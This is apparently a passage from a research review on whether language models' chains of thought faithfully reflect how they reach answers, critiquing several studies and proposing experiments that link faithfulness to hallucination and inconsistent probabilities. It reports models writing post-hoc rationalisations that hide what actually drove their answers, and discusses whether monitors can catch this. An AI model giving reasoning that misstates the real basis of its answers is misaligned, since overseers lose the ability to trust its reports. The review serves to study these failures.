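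This rule would misjudge case B, where the direct answer is "yes". It would count the 31% of chains that end in "no" as faithful, although the reasoning has no effect. It would also count a chain as unfaithful whenever the model could reach the same correct answer without the chain, even if the model used every written step.

| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 chains (%) | Faithfulness score with 1, 5 and 20 chains |
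|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78, 90, 86 | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78, 74.3, 74.3 | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98, 99, 98 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81, 86, 83 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

DeepSeek's score of 0.44 is close to the error rate of its direct answers. With one chain, its reasoned answers were 98% correct, so when a reasoned answer differed from the direct one, the direct one was almost always wrong. If the model learned to do these sums without writing them out, its score would fall, regardless of how its reasoning changed.

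Mehta's study is poor evidence that sampling more chains changes faithfulness. Mehta concludes that the effect of sampling depends on the model, and suggests that Claude "overthinks" when it has to produce several chains. But each chain is a separate draw from the same prompt at the same temperature, so drawing five cannot change what an average chain does, and the score should differ only by sampling error. A rise from 0.27 to 0.89 is far too large for sampling error with 100 problems. Something else probably changed between the runs, such as how the software extracted the answers. An accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible on exactly 100 problems.

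Wan and colleagues used the probabilities of a model's direct answers as a stand-in for its prior beliefs, and treated a belief as strong if those probabilities had low entropy. On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, Mistral 7B tended to keep its direct answer when its belief was strong, whether or not that answer was right. In these cases, its chains of thought were also shorter and gave fewer reasons against the other options.

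Wan and colleagues found that the model's final answer was more likely to differ from the answer its reasoning supported when its belief was weak. So on most questions where reasoning left the answer unchanged, the answer did not contradict the reasoning, although we might expect the model to ignore its reasoning most often on these questions.

One explanation is that strong beliefs shape the reasoning too. If a chain supports what the model would have answered anyway, following the chain and ignoring it lead to the same answer. To separate the two, a second experiment had Mistral 7B and OLMo2-7B exchange chains on two sets of questions, and kept only the chains that supported a different answer from the receiving model's direct one. The receiving model followed the chain in 38% to 51% of cases when its own belief was strong, and in 57% to 83% when it was weak. So even when the direct answer,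 the reasoning and the final answer agree, the reasoning may still have contributed little.

### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

One well-developed test uses contradictory answers as its evidence of unfaithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare two things, then asked the same question with the order swapped. For example, they asked whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. Exactly one answer in each pair should be "yes". The prompts contained no hints or altered reasoning.

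The researchers used 37 properties, such as the areas of US counties and the lengths of books. For each property they wrote 100 pairs of questions with "larger" and 100 with "smaller" (or similar words), which made 7,400 pairs. Each model wrote ten chains of thought per question, and another model classified the answers. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, which means that at least 15 of its 20 answers were the same.
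- Its answers to all the questions about that property and comparison leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained only | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4 |
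| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 7.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 3.2 |

In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking compared the release dates of the film *Puratchikkaaran* and another film. It answered "yes" in all 25 chains when the question put the films in one order, and in 23 of 25 with the order reversed. To support these answers, it gave different release dates for *Puratchikkaaran*. Further checks showed that the model had not learned the date.

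This case combines hallucination, inconsistency and apparently unfaithful reasoning, as Luo and colleagues would expect. But it cannot test their suspicion, because the researchers inferred the unfaithfulness from the contradiction. Their method would also find no unfaithfulness in a model that had settled on "Ajax is north" for no good reason and defended it consistently in both orders.

Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the contradictions as post-hoc reasoning, in which the form of the question favours an answer and the model then writes facts to support it. They acknowledge that they have not established which causes which. The wording of a question could instead change which facts the model recalls, which could then determine its answer. The two answers would still contradict each other, but each would depend on the reasoning written before it, as in case A.

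They give three reasons for preferring their interpretation. First, models sometimes kept the facts constant for one version of a question and varied them for the other. Second, statistical tests confirmed that every model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on particular kinds of question. Third, probes could partly detect these leanings inside the models before the reasoning began. The third reason is weaker than it looks, because a leaning that is present at the start could influence which dates the model recalls, and those dates could still determine the answer. Editing the dates in a finished chain of reasoning would be a more direct check. If the model changed its answer to fit the new dates, that would show the answer depends at least partly on the reasoning.

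Ambiguity could also produce contradictory answers. The pairs were neighbours in a sorted list, so many comparisons were close, and the researchers noticed that many of the unfaithful pairs were ambiguous. A city's area may or may not include its surroundings. If "north of" means that every part of one county lies north of every part of another, "no" can be the right answer whichever county is named first. Ambiguity would not justify changing the standard between the two questions, but the researchers found examples of this. In one, the model used the strict meaning of "north of" for one question and compared the counties' main latitudes for the other.

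Noise is a more serious problem for the rates in the table. Suppose a model knows none of the facts and answers "yes" 60% of the time, independently in each chain. At least 15 of its 20 answers would be "yes" for about 12.6% of pairs. All of these pairs would also meet the other two conditions, so the test would label them unfaithful, and 12.6% is within the range of the reported rates. If the model answered "yes" 55% of the time, the figure would be 5.5%. Noise cannot explain the film case, because a model that answered "yes" 60% of the time would almost never do so 48 times in 50. But some of the other pairs may only show that the model doesn't know the facts and leans slightly towards one answer. More chains per question would be needed to tell.

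The results also depend on how often a model declines to answer. The researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused for lack of information when it could think for only 1,024 tokens, but invented reasons for an answer when it could think for 64,000. Yet of the 551 pairs that were unfaithful at the larger limit, the model had refused or given a similar non-answer at least once on only 104 at the smaller limit. The number of unfaithful pairs rose by about 314, so refusals can explain at most a third of the increase.

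### Reasoning that contradicts its own answer

Some contradictions occur within a single chain. When Arcuschin and colleagues read the chains for 227 pairs of questions, they most often found altered facts, such as release dates for one film that ranged from 1987 to 2013. In 84% of the 45 pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, however, the model sometimes wrote the same reasoning for both questions but failed to reverse its answer. One of the two chains then had reasoning that supported "yes" and an answer of "no", or the reverse. Only 4% of ChatGPT-4o's pairs showed this pattern.

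*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found the same fault mainly in models that accept images. The models had to say which of two objects in a picture was closer to the camera. The researchers added cues that pointed to one option, such as a written hint, asterisks around the option or a thicker box around the object. They then looked at questions that a model answered correctly when the cue favoured the right answer and incorrectly when it favoured the wrong one.

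GPT-4.1 classified each chain by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned but discarded it, or did not mention it. It also marked chains as "inconsistent" if they reasoned accurately towards the correct answer and then gave a different one. One such chain said that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door in the foreground, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer, without mentioning the cue.

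Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that such contradictions could warn a monitor of hidden influences, since a reader can see that something other than the stated reasons produced the answer. A rationalisation without contradictions gives no such warning, so this signal would detect only some unfaithful reasoning, probably the cases that are easiest to notice anyway.

A contradictory chain of thought can also be faithful. In another example, the model wrote that the hinted answer was spatially impossible but that it would give this answer because it had to follow the hint. The model contradicted its answer in its reasoning but still disclosed what caused it. The researchers write more generally that "LLMs often hold inconsistent beliefs which may nevertheless have faithful explanations".

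Like contradictory answers to separate questions, these contradictions can occur even when a model's string probabilities are consistent. If some of the training text argues for one answer and then gives another, an accurate model of that text will sometimes do the same.

### Equal loss, different reasoning

How reliable the written steps are in the training data can determine whether a model uses them, as Wang, Alazali and Zhong found in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026). They trained small language models from scratch on two million arithmetic examples such as

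2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The first expression is the prompt, the second is a written reasoning step, and the last number is the answer. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. For example, 18 − 19 gives 96 instead of −1. The standard model had three layers.

If the training data contain no errors, one model could learn to calculate the answer from the written step, while another could learn to calculate it from the prompt and ignore the step. Both would give the correct answer a probability of 1 on every example and so have zero loss. They would also give the same probabilities to every text the data could contain, so no consistency test on such texts could distinguish them.

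If we change the step from 18 − 19 to 20 − 19 and leave the prompt alone, the first model answers 1 and the second still answers 96, so only the first model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The gaps that Luo and colleagues reported between token orders measure errors in learning the distribution of text. Neither model here has any such error, but the second is still unfaithful.

When Wang and colleagues trained models on error-free data, the models used the written step. The researchers attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since getting the answer takes one operation from the written step and two from the prompt. As one check, they made the simpler expression the prompt and the longer one the written step. The model still relied on the simpler expression, so it skipped its written reasoning.

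In the main experiments, the researchers added two kinds of errors. They replaced a number in the prompt with a random one at rates from 1% to 50%, and they replaced the product in the written step (the 18 in the example) at rates from 0.1% to 90%. The final answer was always correct for the original problem, so a model could reduce its loss by learning which of the two expressions was more reliable.

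After training, they replaced the number in the model's written step with a random one and recorded how often the model's most probable answer stayed the same, and how often the model reached the correct answer after writing a wrong step. At each prompt error rate, both measures stayed close to zero until the step error rate passed a threshold, then rose sharply as the models increasingly skipped the step. The threshold was higher than the prompt error rate, so the models continued to use the written step even when it was somewhat less reliable than the prompt.

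If a preference for simple rules keeps them faithful, models should tolerate more errors in the step when the prompt is harder to solve. They did tolerate more errors when the researchers used prompts with three operations instead of two, although the researchers also changed the modulus to 29. This result fits Jia and Mu's finding that answers depend more on the written steps when a task is harder for the model.

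One training run, with errors in 1% of prompts and 10% of steps, went through four phases:

- The model learned the format of the examples within the first thousand training steps.
- It then calculated its answers from the written step and was right about 90% of the time.
- Next it began to compare the prompt with the step. When they disagreed, it spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers.
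- Finally it calculated its answers from the prompt, ignored the step and was right about 99% of the time.

The entropy of the model's answers rose in the third phase and then fell again, while its training loss kept falling. The loss could fall while entropy rose because a confident wrong answer has a higher loss than an uncertain one. When the prompt and the step disagreed, the prompt was right about eleven times as often, so a model that confidently followed the step was usually wrong, and its loss could be ten nats or more each time. Spreading its probability evenly over 97 numbers gave a loss of only ln 97, or about 4.6 nats.

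Wang and colleagues call this third phase implicit self-verification, because the model behaves as if it checks its step against the prompt. But the rise in entropy is not a reliable sign of the change to unfaithful reasoning. A five-layer model trained on the same kind of data also ended up skipping the step, without a visible rise in entropy. The timing of the phases and the phase in which training ended also varied with the random seed.

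The final phase is this experiment's strongest evidence against the suspicion. By then, the model's probabilities for the answer were very close to the best possible ones for its training data, closer than when it still used its written step. The model became unfaithful as it got better at predicting the text. When the researchers put the errors in 10% of prompts and 1% of steps, the model's probabilities again came close to the best possible ones, but this time it relied on the step. Its faithfulness depended on which expression the data made more useful, and its probabilities could be accurate whether or not it was faithful.

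A further experiment on shortcuts is less convincing. The prompts had the form (a − b) × c, modulo 38, and the researchers report more unfaithfulness when c was 0, 2 or 19, values they expected to let the model guess the answer without the written step. But if c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the step contains, and if c is 19, a random change to the step leaves the answer unchanged half the time. A model that followed every step would therefore still look unfaithful when c is 0 or 19.

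The experiments cover only next-token training on one artificial task with a single written step. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, which could change how much their answers depend on their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues leave this for future work.

### Unfaithfulness and uncertainty

In ordinary language models, unfaithfulness seems to be more closely related to uncertainty than to error. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much a model's answer depends on earlier steps that do not logically support it. A second language model read each chain of thought and picked out the smallest set of steps from which the answer follows. The researchers then obtained the tested model's probabilities for the answer in three contexts: after all the steps, after only the supporting steps, and after none of them. From these they calculated

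D₁ = KL(all steps ‖ supporting steps)

D₂ = KL(supporting steps ‖ no steps)

unfaithfulness of the answer = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

KL is the same divergence as before, summed over the answer's tokens. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 after all the steps, 0.90 after only the supporting steps and 0.50 after no steps. D₁ is then 0.017 nats and D₂ is 0.368, so about 4% of the dependence is unfaithful. A similar calculation for every step gives a score for the whole chain.

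To check the measure, the researchers took an answer Qwen3-30B had already given, told the model that an expert considered it correct, and instructed the model not to reveal this. The unfaithfulness of its answers rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several facts. The increases are small but in the expected direction.

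This measure would not work in case B. If the answer has a probability of 0.69 in all three contexts, D₁ and D₂ are both zero and the score is undefined. The measure shows whether the model depends on the right steps, so it works only if the model depends on some of them. A large change from no steps to the supporting steps also makes D₂ larger and the score lower. As in Mehta's study, a gap between answering without reasoning and answering with it can count in favour of faithfulness.

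Answers with higher unfaithfulness tended to have higher entropy in every model and data set that Liu and colleagues tested, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. Part of this correlation may come from the formula, because D₁ has to be close to zero when a model is almost certain of the same answer after all the steps and after only the supporting ones. The score for the whole chain had no clear relation to the entropy of the answer.

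Neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was right. Liu and colleagues compared wrong and right answers from Qwen3-30B using a statistic that can be converted into an AUROC. Used to detect errors, the unfaithfulness of the answer would have had an AUROC of 0.44 on MATH, 0.44 on the harder Omni-MATH-2 and 0.63 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. By contrast, the experts who labelled FaithCoT-Bench judged reasoning unfaithful more than twice as often when the answer was wrong as when it was right. Those experts looked for gaps and contradictions in the text, while Liu and colleagues measured how the model's probabilities changed.

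The correlation with entropy does not support Luo and colleagues' suspicion either, because a model can be uncertain and still assign perfectly consistent probabilities.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on its own correct solutions. On MATH, this raised accuracy from 75.7% to 78.2%, but it also raised the unfaithfulness of whole chains from 17.3% to 19.8%. Adding a training objective that encouraged each step to depend only on its supporting steps barely changed unfaithfulness (19.7%). Combining this objective with deleting steps that did not lead to the answer lowered unfaithfulness to 18.3%, with an accuracy of 78.8%. On Omni-MATH-2, training on correct solutions left unfaithfulness at about 22%, and the combined method lowered it to 20.9%.

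## Designing an experiment that separates the explanations

The findings so far fit four explanations of why inconsistency, hallucination and unfaithful reasoning can occur together. The causal hypothesis, which is the strongest reading of Luo and colleagues' suspicion, is that inconsistent probabilities cause hallucination and unfaithful reasoning. The common-cause hypothesis is that missing knowledge or incomplete learning causes all three. Luo and colleagues allow for this, because they list the order in which models learn and the complexity of the data among the possible sources of inconsistency.

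Under the overlap hypothesis, the link comes from measurement, because researchers calculate both scores partly from the same answers, for example when a study counts contradictory answers as unfaithful reasoning. Under the separate-causes hypothesis, each failure has its own cause, so a link in one set of questions need not appear in another.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the Wrong Key Wins* that hallucination itself has separate causes: missing knowledge, false knowledge, distracting context and unstable inference. They argue that each kind of error needs a different detector. Their detector removes the most influential keyword from a question and measures how the model's preference between two answers changes. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions about scientists where the model knew the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues had found that semantic entropy did little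 better than guessing on questions of the same kind.

All four hypotheses could be partly true, but they make different predictions.

| Hypothesis | Consistency improves, knowledge fixed | Knowledge added, consistency fixed | Model size grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Failures become rarer | Failures stay about as common | Failures rise or fall with inconsistency |
| Common cause | Failures stay about as common | Failures become rarer | Inconsistency and failures both decline if larger models learn more |
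| Overlap | Only failure scores that share answers with the consistency score improve | Failure scores that share answers with the consistency score hardly change | Scores that share answers move together, but separately measured ones need not |
| Separate causes | Failures stay about as common | Hallucinations about missing facts become rarer, but unfaithful reasoning need not | Each failure changes in its own way |

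Model size is the weakest of the three tests, because larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways. In the GPT-2 models that Luo and colleagues trained, both the gap between forward and backward training and accuracy on BrainBench increased with size. This is some evidence against the causal hypothesis, although BrainBench does not measure hallucination.

Hallucination does not change steadily with size either. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models with questions about things that did not exist. At its best settings, Llama 3.1 invented answers to 40% of these questions with 8 billion parameters, 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion. If inconsistency caused the invented answers, it should also be greatest in the 70-billion-parameter model.

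Fine-tuning a model to add new facts can make it forget old ones. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of fictional people and then fine-tuned them on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models forgot much of what they knew about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented the loss. Adding facts this way could therefore increase hallucination even if the common-cause hypothesis were true. Putting the facts in the prompt avoids this problem, but it can also change consistency, as it may have done in the experiment that varied the number of supporting passages.

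A better method is to control how often each fact appears in the training data. Tong and colleagues did this with 50 pairs of fictional people. The two people in each pair shared four facts and differed in one. They fine-tuned the last four blocks of existing models on text that mentioned one shared fact more often for one person than for the other. The models' preference for the person mentioned more often with that fact grew as the exposure became more uneven. On the paper's preference scale, the shift rose from 0.03 to 0.23 for a Qwen2.5 model, from 0.01 to 0.56 for a Ministral 3 model, and only from 0.00 to 0.06 for a Llama 3.2 model.

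This shows that uneven exposure can cause a wrong preference, but Tong and colleagues did not measure consistency. A simple extension would record the negation gap at each level of exposure. If the gap grew along with the preference, uneven learning would be a common cause of both.

### A link that disappears within groups

The following figures are invented. Suppose a model answers questions about 1,000 facts, half of them common and half rare, and researchers record which answers are inconsistent and which are hallucinated.

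| Facts | Inconsistent answers | Hallucinated | Consistent answers | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 common | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| 500 rare | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 210 (42%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Overall, the model hallucinates more than twice as often when it is inconsistent. But among the common facts the rate is 10% either way, and among the rare facts it is 50% either way. The overall difference arises only because most of the inconsistent answers concern rare facts. A detector based on inconsistency would have an AUROC of 0.64 on all the questions and 0.5 within each group.

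Separating common from rare facts removes the false link between inconsistency and hallucination only if the researchers can tell which facts are which. Suppose they mislabel a fifth of the facts in each group, regardless of how the model answered. The facts labelled common now include 100 rare ones. Among all the facts labelled common, the hallucination rate is 30% for inconsistent answers and 12% for consistent ones, so the false link reappears.

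Mediation analysis offers a more formal way to ask how much of the effect of rarity passes through inconsistency. *A causal machine learning approach to disentangling the pressure-satisfaction pathways in depression* (2025), a study of students, gives the standard definitions:

indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

E means the average. Y is the hallucination rate, and its first number is 1 for rare facts and 0 for common ones. M(1) is how often the model is inconsistent about rare facts, and M(0) is the same for common facts. Y(1, M(0)) is the hallucination rate that rare facts would have if the model were inconsistent about them only as often as about common facts. In the invented example this rate is still 50%, so the indirect effect is zero and the direct effect is 50 − 10 = 40 percentage points.

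If the causal hypothesis were true, the pattern would be different. Suppose the model hallucinated on 60% of the rare facts it answered inconsistently and on 10% of those it answered consistently. The overall rate for rare facts would still be 50%. If the model were inconsistent about only 20% of them, as it is for common facts, the rate would be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. Inconsistency would therefore mediate 30 points of the 40-point total effect.

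These formulas don't remove the need for an experiment. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which used mediation analysis to study how document length affected quality scores, warns that the method assumes no unmeasured factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. An imperfect measure of rarity would break this assumption. The method may also fail to show which variable comes first. When the depression study swapped academic pressure and satisfaction, both the direct and indirect effects remained significant, so its data could not show which came first.

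### Comparing individual questions

The least demanding of the three designs tests whether inconsistency predicts hallucination after controlling for fact frequency and plain confidence. It needs an open-weight model whose training text researchers can search, and several thousand questions with one checkable answer each.

The researchers first estimate how often the training text contains each fact. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted phrases of up to five tokens in a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. Except on questions whose answers were to be copied from a supplied text, models hallucinated less on average when the prompt's phrases were more common. When the training text is not public, researchers need a substitute for these counts. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), which asked models who wrote academic papers, used citation counts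 after checking them against search hits and how often the titles appeared in a searchable corpus. But general fame did not explain the errors about scientists that Hu and colleagues studied, so researchers should count how often the subject and the answer appear together.

Next, they check whether the model knows each fact at all. They can use the procedure in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) and ask each question 20 times, with three randomly chosen worked examples each time, because a single attempt could fail due to an unlucky prompt.

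The researchers then ask each question once more, label the answer against the reference, and record the probability the model gave it. In separate prompts they obtain the model's probabilities for that answer and for its negation, which give the negation gap. They fit

log-odds of hallucination = a + b × gap + c × log(frequency) + d × confidence

on half of the questions and test it on the other half, with and without the gap. If b is positive, a larger gap goes with more hallucination among facts of equal frequency that the model answers with equal confidence. They should also report b without the confidence term, because inconsistency might cause errors partly by lowering the probability of the right answer, and controlling for confidence would hide that.

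A value of b close to zero, with no improvement in prediction on the unused questions, would count against the conjecture, provided the estimate is precise. With 400 inconsistent and 100 consistent answers about rare facts, as in the invented example, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their hallucination rates is about 11 percentage points. A study of that size could easily miss a real effect of five points. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 6,700 rare facts. A positive b would support using inconsistency as a warning sign, but imperfect frequency counts could produce a positive b even without any causal effect.

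No model under test should help write the questions. Hu and colleagues used Gemini to help write theirs, and it then made the fewest errors, so they advise caution in comparing it with the other models.

### Training forward and backward models on invented people

With a synthetic corpus, researchers can know exactly how often each fact appears. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of 100,000 people, each with a unique name and randomly chosen details such as a birth date, university and employer. These details can't be inferred from one another, so a model can state them reliably only if it has learned them. In a 2024 paper of the same name, they counted how many times each fact appeared in training, using new sentence templates and a new sentence order each time.

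The experiment would train pairs of models on such a corpus, one forward and one backward, as Luo and colleagues did with neuroscience papers. It has five steps:

1. Assign each person a frequency at random, so that some appear thousands of times and others only a few times. Leave some people out altogether.
2. Train forward and backward models on the same texts in the same sequence, with one tokenizer, an opening marker and several random starting points.
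3. For each fact, take a biography that contains it and make a copy with a false value that the researchers chose in advance. Calculate how strongly each model prefers the true version.
4. Ask the forward model for the fact in a sentence template that it has not seen for that person, and record whether its answer is false.
5. Test whether disagreement between the two models predicts false answers better than forward perplexity and the number of exposures do alone.

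Step 3 needs a measure for single facts, because perplexity describes a whole text. For each model, let

L = log P(text with the true value) − log P(text with the false value)

The order gap for the fact is the absolute difference between the forward and backward values of L. Two models that had learned the same distribution would have the same L, whatever their token order. Suppose a biography says that James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai, and the false copy says Cairo. If the forward model gives the true version four times the probability of the false one, and the backward model gives it twice the probability, then L is 1.39 forward and 0.69 backward, so the order gap is 0.69 nats.

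Zucchet and colleagues give a baseline for checking whether a model has learned anything about individuals. A model that has learned only how common each city is has a loss equal to the entropy of the city distribution, which is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, for 100 equally common cities. A lower loss means that the model has learned something about individuals. In their experiments, loss stayed at this baseline for a long time before falling, and the plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. If a backward model left this plateau later than its forward partner, the order gap would mostly measure the delay. The researchers should therefore record the gap throughout training as well as at the end.

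The order gap might also predict errors simply because it compares two models, one forward and one backward, and two models that disagree about a fact cannot both be right. The researchers can control for this by measuring the gap between two forward models trained from different random starting points.

The conjecture would lose support if the order gap did not improve the prediction, or if the gap between two forward models improved it just as much. In the second case, disagreement between models would be a sign of poor learning, and token order would have no special role.

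The people left out of training provide another test. Zucchet and colleagues found that models began to make overconfident predictions about unseen people at the same time as they learned about the people in the training data. Nearly every answer about an unseen person will be false, so the outcome to measure should be the probability the model gives its false answer. The model has had no exposure to any of these people, so differences in exposure cannot explain a link between that probability and the order gap.

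A result from invented biographies may not hold for ordinary text. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also used synthetic biographies and acknowledges that they may lack the noise and complexity of natural language. The paper checked its findings on a set of real questions, and this experiment would need a similar check.

### Varying consistency and the use of reasoning

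Neither of these designs tests unfaithful reasoning. To test it, researchers could extend the arithmetic experiments of Wang and colleagues, who varied the errors in the prompt and in a written step to control whether small models used that step. Adding a second control, for consistency, would give four kinds of training data.

To control consistency, the researchers label half of the problems "Problem" and half "Exercise". The label has no bearing on the answer. In the consistent data, 80% of the final answers are right under either label. In the inconsistent data, 90% are right under "Problem" and 70% under "Exercise". The average is 80% in both, but a model that learns the inconsistent data well will give the right answer to the same sum a probability of about 0.9 or 0.7, depending on the label. The researchers combine each version with two error patterns. Errors in 10% of prompts and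 1% of steps should lead models to use the step, while errors in 1% of prompts and 10% of steps should lead them to skip it. The researchers train several models on each combination because the random starting point affects when a model changes from one method to the other.

In this design the researchers create the conflict, so they know where it is. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) did the same by training one model on biographies in which some people had two contradictory universities or employers, and a sibling model on a version without the contradictions.

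They then have to measure whether the answer depends on the written step without using contradictions as evidence. Zaman and Srivastava show how to do this with mediation analysis. Let x be a prompt and c the reasoning that a model wrote for it. Adding a hint gives a new prompt x_h and new reasoning c_h. If p is the probability of the hinted answer,

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

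indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 with the original prompt and reasoning, 0.5 when only the prompt changes, 0.4 when only the reasoning changes, and 0.9 when both change. The direct effect is 0.4 and the indirect effect is 0.3. They add up to 0.7, which is less than the total effect of 0.8 because the hint and the new reasoning reinforce each other. The depression study's formula gives an indirect effect of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so researchers have to state which formula they use.

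When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models and on all three question sets, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when the metadata contained the answer and smaller when black squares marked it. The method can therefore detect different degrees of dependence on written reasoning. It also avoids one weakness of the depression study, because researchers can set the prompt and the reasoning themselves instead of relying on whatever combinations occur.

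In the arithmetic experiment, a second sum replaces the hinted prompt, and its correct step replaces the hinted reasoning. The effect will be entirely indirect if the model always uses the written step, and entirely direct if it never does. The researchers should also make a change that ought not to matter, such as replacing one label with the other, to see how much the answer varies anyway. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) used controls of this kind inside models. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the features shared by reasoning and prediction changed the answer's probability by 0.77, while removing comparison sets changed it by 0.002 to 0.041.

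It would count against the conjecture if models trained on consistent and inconsistent data depended equally on the written step, at both settings of the prompt and step errors. If inconsistent data made models skip the step more often, that would be the first direct evidence that the conjecture holds for unfaithful reasoning. The same four groups also test the opposite direction, by showing whether models that skip the step respond more to the meaningless label.

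### How these studies can go wrong

Some apparent inconsistency comes from paraphrases that are not equivalent. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "the bridge was completed in 1932" can have different probabilities, because a bridge may open months after its completion. A gap between a model's probabilities for two statements suggests this problem if it remains when the prompt contains all the relevant facts, or if unrelated models show a similar gap on the same pair. People who have not seen the models' answers should check whether one statement in each pair could be true and the other false.

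Errors by a grading model are harder to notice, because its overall agreement with people can be high even when it is nearly useless. In Zaman and Srivastava's study, the model that checked chains of thought for mentions of the hint agreed with the researchers' labels 80% of the time. But only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If these figures come from one sample, about 16% of the chains mentioned the hint, so a grader that never reported a mention would have agreed with the researchers 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings did not change. Researchers studying inconsistency should check the grader separately on consistent and inconsistent answers, because a grader that wrongly marks more of the inconsistent answers as hallucinations will create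 a false link between inconsistency and hallucination.

Measuring agreement and hallucination on the same samples can create a correlation between them by chance alone. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly. In ten samples per question, it may answer one question correctly ten times and another six times. The second question then has lower agreement and a higher hallucination rate, although the two are equally difficult for the model. *Place Matters* (2025), a study of questions about local law, reports a rank correlation of −0.89 between how often the most common answer recurred and the hallucination rate. If both numbers come from the same samples, part of such a correlation is due to this effect. Researchers can detect the problem by measuring agreement on one set of samples and errors on another, which removes the false part of the correlation.

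Counting declined answers as accurate can make a cautious model look more knowledgeable. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 300 incorrectly, and declines the other 100. After consistency training, it answers 500 correctly and 200 incorrectly, and declines 300. If a study counts everything except a wrong answer as accurate, accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, even though the model answers 100 fewer questions correctly. The opposite mistake is to count every refusal as a hallucination. Hu and colleagues counted answers that named neither scientist as errors, but their main test produced only two such answers. Reporting right, wrong and declined answers separately avoids both mistakes.
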